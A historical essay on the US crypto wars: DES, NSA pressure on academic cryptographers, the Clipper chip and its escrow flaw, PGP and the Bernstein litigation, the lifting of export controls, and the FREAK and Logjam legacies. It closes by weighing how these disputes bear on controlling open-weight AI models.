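# The crypto wars over encryption export controls and their use as a precedent for AI

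## The NSA, academic cryptographers and the Clipper chip, 1975–1996

The crypto wars were a series of disputes, mainly from the 1970s to 2000, over access to strong encryption, which even a well-funded government cannot break by trying every key. The US government tried to limit who could study, build, publish and export it. Academic cryptographers, computer companies and civil liberties groups resisted, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the limits. People debating controls on AI models and chips now cite the episode as a precedent but draw opposite lessons from it.

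Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The scrambling follows a fixed procedure, called a cipher, and the key is a string of bits (ones and zeros) that determines how the procedure scrambles the message. If the cipher is good, an eavesdropper has no better method than to try the keys one by one. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. A purpose-built code-breaking machine of the late 1990s could test about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key takes about 12 seconds, and trying every 56-bit key takes about nine days. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 10²⁰ years, billions of times the age of the universe.

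Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to communicate secretly needed the same secret key in advance, and somebody had to deliver it. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a solution, public-key cryptography. Each person publishes one key and keeps another private, which lets two strangers set up a secret conversation over an open line. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised a practical system, RSA, whose security rests on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. After *Scientific American* described it, 7,000 people wrote to request the technical report, according to Stanford's alumni magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

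The National Security Agency (NSA) welcomed none of this. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the agency's two jobs as intercepting and deciphering the communications of foreign governments and protecting the secret communications of the United States. A better public cipher may help with the second job, but it hurts the first, because foreign governments read journals and buy equipment too. The law also treated encryption as a weapon, because for decades almost nobody but armies and governments had wanted it. Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, recalled to Corrigan-Gibbs that the only other early customers were drug dealers. Encryption was on the State Department's list of munitions, so exporters needed a licence under the department's arms rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

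### The Data Encryption Standard

The first dispute was over a cipher the government had asked for. In 1973 and 1974, the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) invited companies to submit a cipher to protect the government's unclassified computer data. IBM submitted one that grew out of its work on securing cash transactions, and NBS asked the NSA to help evaluate it. The resulting Data Encryption Standard (DES) became official in July 1977 with a 56-bit key.

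Critics charged that the NSA had got the key shortened so that it could search all the keys itself, and that it had hidden a trapdoor in the S-boxes, the substitution tables central to the cipher. At a workshop in August 1976, NBS officials said that a full search would take their existing machines 17,000 years, or about 130,000 keys a second. Most of those present thought that a special-purpose machine costing $10 million to $12 million could do it in six months to ten years, but would take two to ten years to build. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. A second workshop, in September 1977, found the algorithm sound. But IBM would not disclose all its design criteria, because the NSA had asked it to keep some of the test findings secret, and the critics were not reassured.

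In 1978 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, a short public summary of a classified inquiry. The committee cleared the NSA of tampering with the standard (DES). It found that IBM had designed the algorithm and made the decisions about it, and that the NSA had helped indirectly with the S-boxes and certified the final algorithm as free of known weaknesses. The committee also found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". Most of the scientists it consulted thought DES would be adequate for at least five to ten years.

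That sentence about key size was an understatement. Corrigan-Gibbs reports from declassified documents that the NSA tried to bring IBM down from 64 bits to 48, and that they settled on 56. At 90 billion keys a second, searching all 48-bit keys takes 52 minutes, while searching all 64-bit keys takes six and a half years. So Inman was misleading at best when he told an audience in 1979 that the accusation that the NSA had intervened to weaken the standard was "totally false". He later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the aim was protection that would hold against a company's competitors but not against a country with a dedicated code-breaking effort.

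There is much less evidence for the trapdoor charge. In Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), an NSA official named George, who had served on one of the teams that evaluated DES, said the agency wanted the algorithm to be as strong as possible because the US government and US banks would depend on it. He was not a neutral witness, and his claim cannot be true of the key, but the record fits his account of the rest of the design. DES remained a standard in the form of Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times, until its successor began to replace it in 2001.

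### A letter and two secrecy orders

The next fight after DES was over whether academics could publish research on encryption at all. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Diffie and Hellman's paper. He noted that ITAR covered encryption and argued that the society and its authors might be breaking federal law by publishing and "exporting" articles on it. An IEEE symposium at Cornell University that October was to include new work by Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* soon found out that he worked for the NSA.

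Hellman took the letter to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz. In his memo, Hellman granted that secrecy about codes had served the Allies well in the Second World War, but argued that businesses now needed encryption too, and that leaving them without it itself threatened national security. He added that he had once asked the NSA which topics to avoid and got no answer. Schwartz thought publication was legal. He promised that Stanford would defend Hellman in court, but warned that if Hellman lost, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you". On Schwartz's advice, the students did not present their own papers. They stood on the stage at Cornell while Hellman, who had tenure, spoke for them, and the government took no action.

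The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own and found no government harassment of researchers. But it conceded that the regulations were so vague that the uncertainty alone hurt scholarly work. That uncertainty seems a fairer measure of the harm than the number of prosecutions. Although nobody was charged, two graduate students kept silent about their own results because no one could tell them what the law was.

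In April 1978, the month the committee published those findings, the government used a power that was not in such doubt. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 required the Patent Office to order an applicant to keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency believed that disclosing it would harm national security. An applicant who disobeyed faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order for an encryption device. It gave no reasons and did not explain how to appeal. Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors in Seattle received one for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Newspapers reported both cases. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October.

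Inman gave different explanations for the two secrecy orders. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), he blamed the Davida order on a bureaucratic error by middle managers, who had requested it although the material was already in print. He then set up a higher-level review. When the reviewers disagreed about the Nicolai application, Inman requested the order himself, on the principle that in doubtful cases one should err on the side of national security. Publicity was the only check that worked in either case. The committee noted that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate, though thousands were in force.

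### Inman's case and the voluntary review

In October 1978 Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director. In a public speech in January 1979, he said that the NSA could read some foreign codes, and that if American academics published work on the same problems, they would duplicate some of its successes and foreign targets would improve their codes. The academics might also discover and expose the principles behind America's own secret equipment. Wallerstein adds that code machines stay in service for decades, which outsiders tended to miss. In 1982 the government was still using some from soon after the Second World War and was designing others to last until 2030, so a published discovery could shorten the life of equipment that was expensive to replace.

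These were serious reasons, and Inman proposed safeguards. He said any limit on publication inside the United States should cover only a central core of critical information, with the burden of proof on the government, review by a court and compensation for losses. But he could not show outsiders his evidence, because it was secret. Wallerstein also records that too much secrecy could itself damage national security, because an economy that ran on electronic data needed good encryption against fraud and sabotage.

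At first Inman wanted a law. *Science* compared the authority he sought to the government's power to classify anyone's work on atomic energy. The NSA's lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could hold back sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison for offenders. The bill was "dead on arrival", according to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs. Congress and the Carter administration were trying to reduce the Pentagon's control over trade and research at the time.

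The NSA also sought influence over cryptography research through its funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American basic science, had agreed to send the NSA its cryptography grant proposals for comment. In August 1980 an NSF official telephoned Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his proposal. Inman told *Science* that the NSA simply wanted to fund the work itself. In letters to the NSF, as summarised by Wallerstein, he argued that open publication of the probable results would seriously harm national security. Adleman refused the NSA's money, fearing that it would classify what he found, and called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion between agencies". He got his NSF grant that December, on condition that he report potentially classifiable results and withhold them for up to 60 days while officials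 decided whether to classify them. MIT objected to the same clause for Rivest and negotiated different wording.

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers but rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. They recommended a trial of voluntary review instead. Denning (1981) presented their conclusions to the profession in *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group*, published in the journal of the ACM, the main American society of computer scientists. An author would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would return it promptly and explain,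 as far as it could, any cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither author nor publisher had to comply, even after an appeal.

Hellman voted for the plan. Davida alone dissented, and wrote a minority report against any restraint. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge directly applicable to working systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would be the first step towards a compulsory one.

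Wallerstein reports that about 46 papers had gone through the NSA's voluntary review by 1982. The NSA saw a security problem in two of them, and the parties settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. These numbers are too limited to show either that the danger was small or that the system worked, because an author who expected trouble could simply not submit. The NSA also worried that a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical breakthrough, might be published while reviewers were still reading it. Conditions were also unusually favorable. The field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, it produced fewer than 100 papers a year, and the single agency responsible for review understood them. The scheme lasted about a decade and then, Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs, it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

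Both men had second thoughts. Inman found that foreign governments took up the new methods more slowly than he had feared, so the loss of intelligence was smaller than the NSA had projected. He said that in hindsight he would have asked how soon the academics could supply encryption to protect American companies. Hellman still believed he had been right to publish most of what he did, but he regretted how he had made the decision. He said he had gone ahead for the sake of his own influence without stopping to ask whether it was right, which could have ended very badly with a different technology.

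### The Clipper chip

By the early 1990s the argument had moved from papers to products. No US law stopped Americans from using strong encryption at home, and Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP had made it available to anyone with a computer. But the government did control exports. A company could not expect a licence to sell encryption abroad if it was too strong for the NSA to break, which in practice meant keys of more than about 40 bits in mass-market software.

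In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would sit between a telephone and its handset and encrypt calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011), who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative, AT&T agreed to switch to it, and the government promised to buy a large number of the new devices, which sold for more than $1,000 each. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the plan as "a voluntary program to improve security and privacy of telephone communications" (quoted in ACM, 1994). Three decades later the chipmaker Nvidia invoked the plan in arguments over controls built into AI chips.

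The plan was an example of key escrow, in which third parties hold copies of keys so that the authorities can decrypt messages. Its centrepiece was a tamper-resistant chip, Clipper, with a secret NSA cipher named Skipjack. Skipjack had an 80-bit key, and the machine that searches all 56-bit keys in nine days would need more than 400,000 years for 80 bits. The government was therefore offering far stronger encryption than DES, on condition that it kept a way in. The way in worked like this:

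1. Each chip had its own serial number and its own permanent unit key. The government split a copy of the unit key into two shares and gave one to each of two agencies, the escrow agents. Neither share was any use without the other.
2. At the start of a call the two devices agreed on a fresh session key, and the chips encrypted the conversation with Skipjack under that key.
3. Each chip also sent a Law Enforcement Access Field of 128 bits. It contained the serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted under the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), a short number computed from other data so that the receiving chip could detect a false field. The chip encrypted the whole field under a "family key" common to all Clipper devices. Without a valid field, the chip at the other end refused to decrypt.
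4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap recorded the call along with the field. They opened the field with the family key and read the serial number.
5. They took the number to the two agencies, which each released a share. The two shares together gave the unit key, the unit key unlocked the session key, and the session key unlocked the call.

Everything depended on step 3. If users could send a false field that the other chip accepted, they would have Skipjack without the escrow.

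Blaze found out how to do this on hardware that the NSA had given him. The agency had invited him to its headquarters, given him a Tessera, a computer card whose chip had the same escrow mechanism as Clipper, and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. A chip receiving a field could not check the serial number or the encrypted session key, because it did not have the sending chip's unit key. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which had 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore test made-up fields on his own chip until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts, and send that one. The receiving chip would accept it, and the call would go ahead, encrypted with Skipjack. A police officer who opened the field would find a meaningless serial number and a useless key.

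The New York Times (1994) ran the story at the top of its front page that June. It reported that the flaw let two people hold a conversation that the police could not unscramble, but did not help a third party listen in. AT&T objected that Blaze had tested a card for stored data and e-mail, whereas its telephone device created the field in real time and gave the user no access to it. The objection was fair for the telephone, but not for the escrow mechanism, which the two products shared. NIST (1994), formerly the NBS, replied that the basic design objective "was met" and that the technology was still the only one of its kind. Clipper's defenders could also argue that a determined criminal had easier ways to avoid a wiretap than running 65,000 trials on a chip, but if so, it was hard to see which criminals Clipper would catch.

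### Why Clipper failed

Blaze thinks that his paper may have hastened the chip's end, but that key escrow would have failed even with a sound mechanism. A longer checksum would have made his attack infeasible without solving the other problems.

Distrust was the most obvious of them. Buyers had to accept a cipher that the NSA had designed in secret and that outside experts could not examine, along with a government database of keys that would become a bigger target for spies and thieves as it grew. The chip was described as voluntary, but the Times reported fears in the industry that a federal standard would be a first step towards requiring it in private products or in equipment for export.

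Clipper also cost more because it needed a special chip, whereas by the 1990s a programmer could add encryption to a product in software for almost nothing. Only AT&T built a full product around Clipper, and the Department of Justice was the only large customer.

Foreign buyers had the least reason to want Clipper. A bank in Frankfurt gained nothing from a telephone whose keys were held by two agencies in Washington, and foreign manufacturers, which the US government could not control, were free to offer strong encryption without escrow. Permission to export Clipper was supposed to make it attractive to American companies, but customers abroad did not want it.

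It is harder to say whether the Clipper chip's failure hurt the police much. Blaze points to the official wiretap statistics for 2010, when investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and it did not keep them from the evidence in any of the six. They had learned to get at messages on the computers at either end, where the text is readable. The statistics are good evidence that the worst predictions of 1993 had not come true by 2010, but weaker evidence about later years, because they predate the smartphones that Apple and Google redesigned around 2014 so that the companies themselves could not unlock them. They also leave out any investigation in which the police expected encryption and never asked for a wiretap.

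The Clipper chip had failed by 1996, but key escrow continued for a few more years under the name "key recovery", because officials still controlled export licences and could offer easier terms to companies that built it into their products.

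## PGP, the Bernstein case and the relaxation of export controls, 1991–2000

Until the end of 1996, the US government controlled encryption exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which listed encryption software alongside tanks, gun carriers and body armour. Anyone unsure whether a product belonged on the list filed a "commodity jurisdiction" request with the State Department, which consulted the NSA. If the department decided that the product belonged there, anyone who wilfully exported it without a licence risked ten years in prison and a $1 million fine.

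The 40-bit limit came from a 1992 bargain between software publishers and the government. Mass-market programs that used either of two commercial ciphers, RC2 and RC4, with keys of no more than 40 bits could move to the Commerce Department's list, where the rules were looser, after a quicker review. Companies had to either maintain a separate, stronger version for domestic customers or sell everyone the weak one. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, built a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everybody else, but many Americans used the weak one too because it was easier to download. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, recovered the key to a message from the export version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations. IBM's Lotus division reached a different compromise for its Notes software. Foreign customers got 64-bit keys, but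 the program sent 24 of the bits along in a form that only the NSA could read, so the agency still had just 40 to search.

### PGP on disk and on paper

Export controls could not stop people from giving software away. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") in June 1991, while the Senate was considering a bill urging makers of communications equipment to guarantee the government access to plain text. Others posted PGP on American bulletin boards and internet newsgroups, and copies soon appeared abroad.

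In 1993 federal prosecutors in California began to investigate whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. PGP continued to spread during the three years he was under threat of prosecution. The prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why, so no court decided whether putting a program on an American computer that foreigners can reach counts as exporting it.

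Zimmermann's supporters had meanwhile found a way around the export controls, because the government had never treated books as munitions. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's complete source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a printed book in a typeface that scanners could read. In 1997 PGP's makers printed a newer version in books totaling more than 6,000 pages and shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned and proofread the pages and rebuilt the program.

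Phil Karn, an engineer, also challenged the different treatment of printed and electronic code in court. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether export controls applied to *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints source code for several ciphers. The department replied that it had no jurisdiction over the book. A week later Karn asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified it as a defence article. He lost two appeals within the department and then sued.

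In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Richey (1996) ruled for the government. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what went on the munitions list and that the constitutional claims were "meritless". He reasoned that the government was regulating what the diskette could do, regardless of the ideas it conveyed, and that such a rule stands if it serves an important interest without burdening speech more than necessary. Karn's application did not help his case, because it offered the diskette to people who wanted to build encryption into their programs. A disk was more convenient than a book for that purpose. But a foreign intelligence service could pay someone to type in the printed code, so the distinction between paper and disk mainly inconvenienced people whom the NSA had least reason to fear.

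### Bernstein v. United States

Daniel Bernstein's challenge went further than Karn's. As a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, he noticed that the government did not restrict hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint used to detect tampering. He devised Snuffle, a method for turning a hash function into a cipher. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether export controls covered his paper on Snuffle and two source files, one to encrypt and one to decrypt. The department classified Snuffle as a munition. When he asked about the items separately in 1993, it treated the paper as a munition too, and dropped that position only after he sued in February 1995 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group.

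Judge Marilyn Patel ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code was speech, so his case could proceed. In December 1996 she held that ITAR's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before something may be published. By then the government had moved encryption to the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and Bernstein challenged those too. In August 1997, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, Patel struck down the new rules on the same ground. She thought both sides had exaggerated. Bernstein's lawyers wrote as if consequences didn't matter once something counted as speech, and the government's lawyers wrote as if what code does could be separated from what it expresses. She saw "no clear line between communication and its consequences". Her order protected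 anyone who published Snuffle, but the appeals court suspended it within a month.

A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her ruling by two votes to one in May 1999. Judge Fletcher first held that source code is expression, at least as cryptographers use it. They write it to explain methods to one another precisely, much as mathematicians write equations, and a computer cannot run it until another program has translated it into object code, the machine's own instructions. She held that source code was still protected even though it also helps to control a computer.

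She then found that the Commerce rules had none of the safeguards American courts have required for licensing speech since a 1965 case about film censorship: a short deadline, prompt review by a judge, and a duty on the censor to go to court and prove the case. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Officials could also refuse whatever they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which gave them nearly unlimited discretion. Fletcher stressed that much software is not expressive, but the panel could not separate source code from the rest of the software rules. The decision therefore reached other encryption products as well, as the U.S. Department of Justice complained in *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999).

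Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that source code was mainly a tool. He argued that most people who export it want a working program, and only a few use it to discuss ideas. Bernstein might be one of those few and could ask a court to protect his own publication, but he was not entitled to have the controls struck down for everyone, including software sellers who were not expressing ideas. This was a good objection, because the panel based its reasoning on how academics use code but also removed controls on companies that were not taking part in any academic exchange.

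Very little of the Ninth Circuit's decision survived as law. The government asked for a rehearing before a larger panel, and Chief Judge Hug's order granting it, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrew the opinion, so it is not a precedent. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government issued looser rules. According to *Bernstein v. United States*, Bernstein's list of filings, the court cancelled the rehearing that month and sent the case back to Patel in April, as both sides had recommended.

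Bernstein filed a new complaint in 2002, arguing that the rules still burdened researchers. At a hearing that October, the government's lawyer promised that it would not enforce several parts of them. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 and told Bernstein that he could return if he faced a "concrete threat of enforcement". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court entered judgment for the government because Bernstein lacked standing to sue, and that he received no relief. Some accounts wrongly describe this outcome as a settlement. Patel's earlier rulings are still in the law reports, but a trial judge's decisions do not bind other courts, and the rules she struck down no longer exist.

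The remaining plaintiff, Peter Junger, looked weaker. He was a law professor in Ohio who wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export the printed first chapter of his textbook, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled code. He lost in the trial court. In April 2000 Chief Judge Martin (2000), writing for the Sixth Circuit in *Junger v. Daley*, reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a post on a law blog, called *Junger* the leading case on cryptography rights once Bernstein's had ended.

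In *Junger*, Martin set out an intermediate standard of review, under which the government may restrict speech if it shows that the harms are real and that the rule would reduce them, but he did not apply it. He wrote that national security could outweigh the right to publish, but that the record did not settle whether it did here. He sent the case back for the trial court to decide first whether Junger could challenge the new rules as a whole. The one appellate ruling still standing therefore held that source code is speech but left open how far the government may restrict it. Arguments over whether model weights are speech have to start from that ruling.

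### How the controls came down

The rules were already changing while these cases were in the courts. In May 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published a study that Congress had requested. Most of its members had received classified briefings. The committee concluded that wider use of encryption would on balance do more good than harm, that the public could debate the subject without access to classified information, and that the government should relax export controls step by step, starting with 56-bit DES. These conclusions weakened the argument, which officials had used since Inman's day, that outsiders would agree with them if they could see the classified evidence.

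President Clinton moved only part of the way. Executive Order 13026, of November 1996, transferred non-military encryption from ITAR to the EAR. Under the rule that followed on 30 December, companies could export 56-bit products after a single review, but only if they promised to develop products with key recovery, the renamed key escrow. Other changes brought in restrictions that the EAR did not place on ordinary software:

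- The EAR normally exempts software that anyone can obtain. Encryption software lost that exemption.
- Clinton declared that exports could harm the country even where foreigners could buy comparable products elsewhere, which cut off the usual argument from foreign availability.
- Posting encryption software on the internet counted as exporting it, unless the person took precautions to keep foreigners out. The EAR's general definition of an export also covered giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, a "deemed export".
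- Printed source code remained free to export, while the same code on a disk did not. The District Court called the note explaining this "intriguing if somewhat baffling".

The 56-bit limit did not last long. In July 1998 the EFF showed that 56-bit keys were too weak to protect a bank when it unveiled a machine, built for less than $250,000, that found a DES key in 56 hours. The machine tested 90 billion keys a second and found the right one after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. Most experts at the 1976 workshop had expected such a machine to cost at least $10 million.

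That September the White House dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and let companies sell stronger ones to banks, insurers and some other industries, mostly in friendly countries. It also tried to get other governments to adopt similar controls. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on exports of arms and related technology, extended its controls to strong encryption but exempted shorter keys. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, describe this as a short-lived success for the old policy, which the European Union effectively ended in 2000 by removing controls on encryption trade among its members. The United States then relaxed its rules for those countries.

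Part of Congress was pressing in the same direction. More than half the House sponsored the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have lifted controls on most encryption exports. But the House intelligence committee rewrote the 1997 version to require key recovery inside the United States, as the director of the FBI wanted. The bill never reached a floor vote. For two years, American users had some reason to fear that Congress would settle the export question by restricting encryption at home too.

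On 16 September 1999 the White House relented and announced that companies would be able to sell encryption of any key length to private customers in almost any country after a technical review. The rule took effect on 14 January 2000. It was most lenient on published source code, which people could post on the internet without a licence or a review, and without checking who downloaded it, once they had sent the government a copy or the web address.

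Most commercial products still needed the review, and sellers had to report many of their exports afterwards. Products other than ordinary retail ones needed a licence if the buyer was a foreign government, and exports to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, including Iran and North Korea, were still banned. Bernstein's lawyers objected to the duty to notify, pointing out that nobody had to notify the NSA before publishing the same code on paper (McCullagh, 2003, *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*). Karn let his case lapse and wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

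### Why the government gave way

Popular accounts give the lawsuits much of the credit, and McCullagh wrote that the Clinton administration relaxed the export rules in response to them. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* gives a more cynical account, in which the government improved its rules whenever a court looked likely to strike them down, and so avoided a binding defeat.

The government denied this about the 1996 changes. In a later filing, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the Justice Department noted that Clinton had announced the move to Commerce three weeks before Patel's December ruling, and that the new rules kept largely the same licensing policy. The dates are right, but Patel had already held in April that source code was speech. Clinton also said in his order that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity"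 and not for any information in it, wording very probably chosen with a judge in mind.

The lawsuits are a good explanation for the 2000 rule's exemption for published source code, which lifted the licence requirement from the activity Bernstein had sued over while his rehearing was still pending. The lawsuits do much less to explain why Microsoft and Netscape could start selling 128-bit browsers abroad. The government had won in the trial court against both Karn and Junger, and it might well have won the Bernstein rehearing.

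For commercial products, the better explanation is that the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. The count did not measure quality or sales, but some of the products were very good. Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, had written a free encryption library, SSLeay, which grew into OpenSSL and later secured a large share of the world's web servers. Another Australian program, Fortify, upgraded the export version of Netscape's browser from 40-bit to 128-bit encryption.

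Foreign availability cannot fully explain the relaxation, because Clinton had considered it in 1996 and set it aside. By 1999, online shopping had also become a large business that depended on encryption, the EFF had publicly broken the compromise key length, and more than half the House had backed a bill that would have taken the decision away from the administration. Diffie and the policy scholar Susan Landau, as summarised by Ruohonen and Kimppa, also point to slower changes such as the end of the Cold War, the deregulation of finance and computing, and globalisation. Those trends made the controls harder to defend every year, but they do not explain why the controls fell in September 1999. Congress and the software industry are likelier causes of that timing.

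### Did the controls fail?

The export controls almost immediately failed to stop anyone determined to get strong encryption. Dissidents, drug traffickers and foreign ministries could use PGP from 1991 onward, and the government never found a way to recall it.

Most people, however, use whatever encryption comes with their software, and for them the controls worked for years. Netscape had a 128-bit browser in 1995, but the ordinary version that foreigners downloaded had far weaker encryption until 2000. The controls thus delayed strong encryption in the world's most popular software by about five years, just as people were starting to bank and shop online. An agency that collects foreign communications in bulk benefits from weak defaults even if its most careful targets avoid them. Someone who judges the controls by the NSA's purposes could reasonably call them a success that ended when they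 became too expensive.

How much the NSA gained is still secret, but one piece of public evidence suggests that export rules were not the main obstacle to encryption. At the start of 2014, fourteen years after the relaxation, the Firefox browser loaded fewer than a third of web pages over encrypted connections. Website owners had been free to encrypt all that time, and most had not done so. The five years are therefore probably the most that the controls themselves contributed, at least for the web.

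The harm from the controls is easier to see. One industry-backed estimate in 1998 put the loss to the American economy at $35 billion to $96 billion over five years, but it carries little weight because the range is so wide and the source had an interest in the result. The harm to security is better documented, and some of it came long after the controls ended. To satisfy the old rules, web software had included "export-grade" modes in which the keys that set up a connection had only 512 bits. An attacker can break an RSA key of that length by factoring a 512-bit number rather than trying every possible key, and an international team took months to factor one in 1999. Programmers left the weak modes in place after 2000 because removing them might break old systems.

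In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that exploited websites' continued support for export-grade encryption. An attacker between a browser and a website, for instance on a public wireless network, could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website then replied with a 512-bit RSA key, which many browsers accepted because of programming errors, although they had not requested it. The attacker could factor the key in about seven hours for roughly $100 of rented computing. Many sites reused the same key for long periods, so factoring it once let the attacker decrypt many connections. At the time of the announcement, about 37% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates would still supply such keys.

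Logjam, which David Adrian and colleagues published two months later in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), did the same to the Diffie-Hellman key exchange. It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, not a programming error in the browser. The website's signature did not cover the choice of encryption mode, so the browser could not detect that someone had changed the request. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number, and after a week of computing on that prime, the team could break an individual connection in about a minute.

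Both attacks required the attacker to be on the network between the two parties, and nobody has shown that criminals used either one before the researchers published. Software makers also deserve some of the blame, because they had fifteen years to delete the old modes. But those modes existed only because the government had demanded weak encryption. The sites that the FREAK researchers found exposed included the NSA's.

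## The precedent in arguments over open weights and access to AI models

In today's arguments over AI, the closest counterpart to PGP's source code is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights, the model's architecture (the design of its network) and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download, alter and pass on. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. Opponents of government limits on either kind of access borrow three arguments from the crypto wars: controls cannot work, they violate free speech, and they leave everyone less secure.

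### Copies and foreign equivalents

The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters in December 2026 that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," a remark also quoted in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). He was talking about research on code-breaking, but others say much the same about AI models. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI is nothing like plutonium, because it is made of mathematics and code, and that it was already too widespread to contain.

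The argument is right that model weights can be copied as perfectly as PGP and that no government can recall them once people have downloaded them. But Phil Zimmermann needed only a home computer to write PGP, whereas training a leading AI model takes a data centre full of specialised chips, which few companies can afford. Officials can find those companies and apply controls to them before they publish anything, when there are no copies to recall.

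Foreign availability is a harder problem for anyone who favours controls. There are far fewer foreign developers of leading models than there were foreign encryption products in 1999, but only one needs to publish an equivalent model. Wheatley reports that some experts put China's best models only about 90 days behind the American ones. The estimate is rough, and a lab that is 90 days behind in general may be much further behind in a particular dangerous skill. If the estimate is about right, though, a control on American weights would provide a delay of months, compared with about five years for the encryption controls.

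The encryption controls worked mainly on people who kept their default software. Controls on models could rely on this much less, because an official who fears that a model will help someone break into a power grid is worried about the few people who would go looking for it. But PGP ran on any personal computer, while the largest models need expensive hardware, so a lone attacker may have a copy but be unable to run it, though a foreign intelligence service could.

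### Are weights speech?

In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, asked for comments on the risks and benefits of open-weight models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, and Mozilla led a joint reply from civil society organisations and academics. They warned that courts might find First Amendment problems in export controls on publishing weights, and that such controls could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". They relied on the line of cases that began with Bernstein's.

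In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein replied that these cases establish much less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. He reads *Bernstein* to mean only that "just because something is code does not mean that it is not speech". Judge Fletcher expressly left object code out of her holding, and Rozenshtein thinks weights are closer to object code than to source code, because they mainly instruct a machine and even a skilled engineer cannot tell what they mean by reading them.

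The size of a model supports his argument. PGP's makers could print their program in a little over 6,000 pages. A model with 100 billion weights, each written as four characters, would fill about 80 million pages at 5,000 characters a page, and nobody would learn much from reading them.

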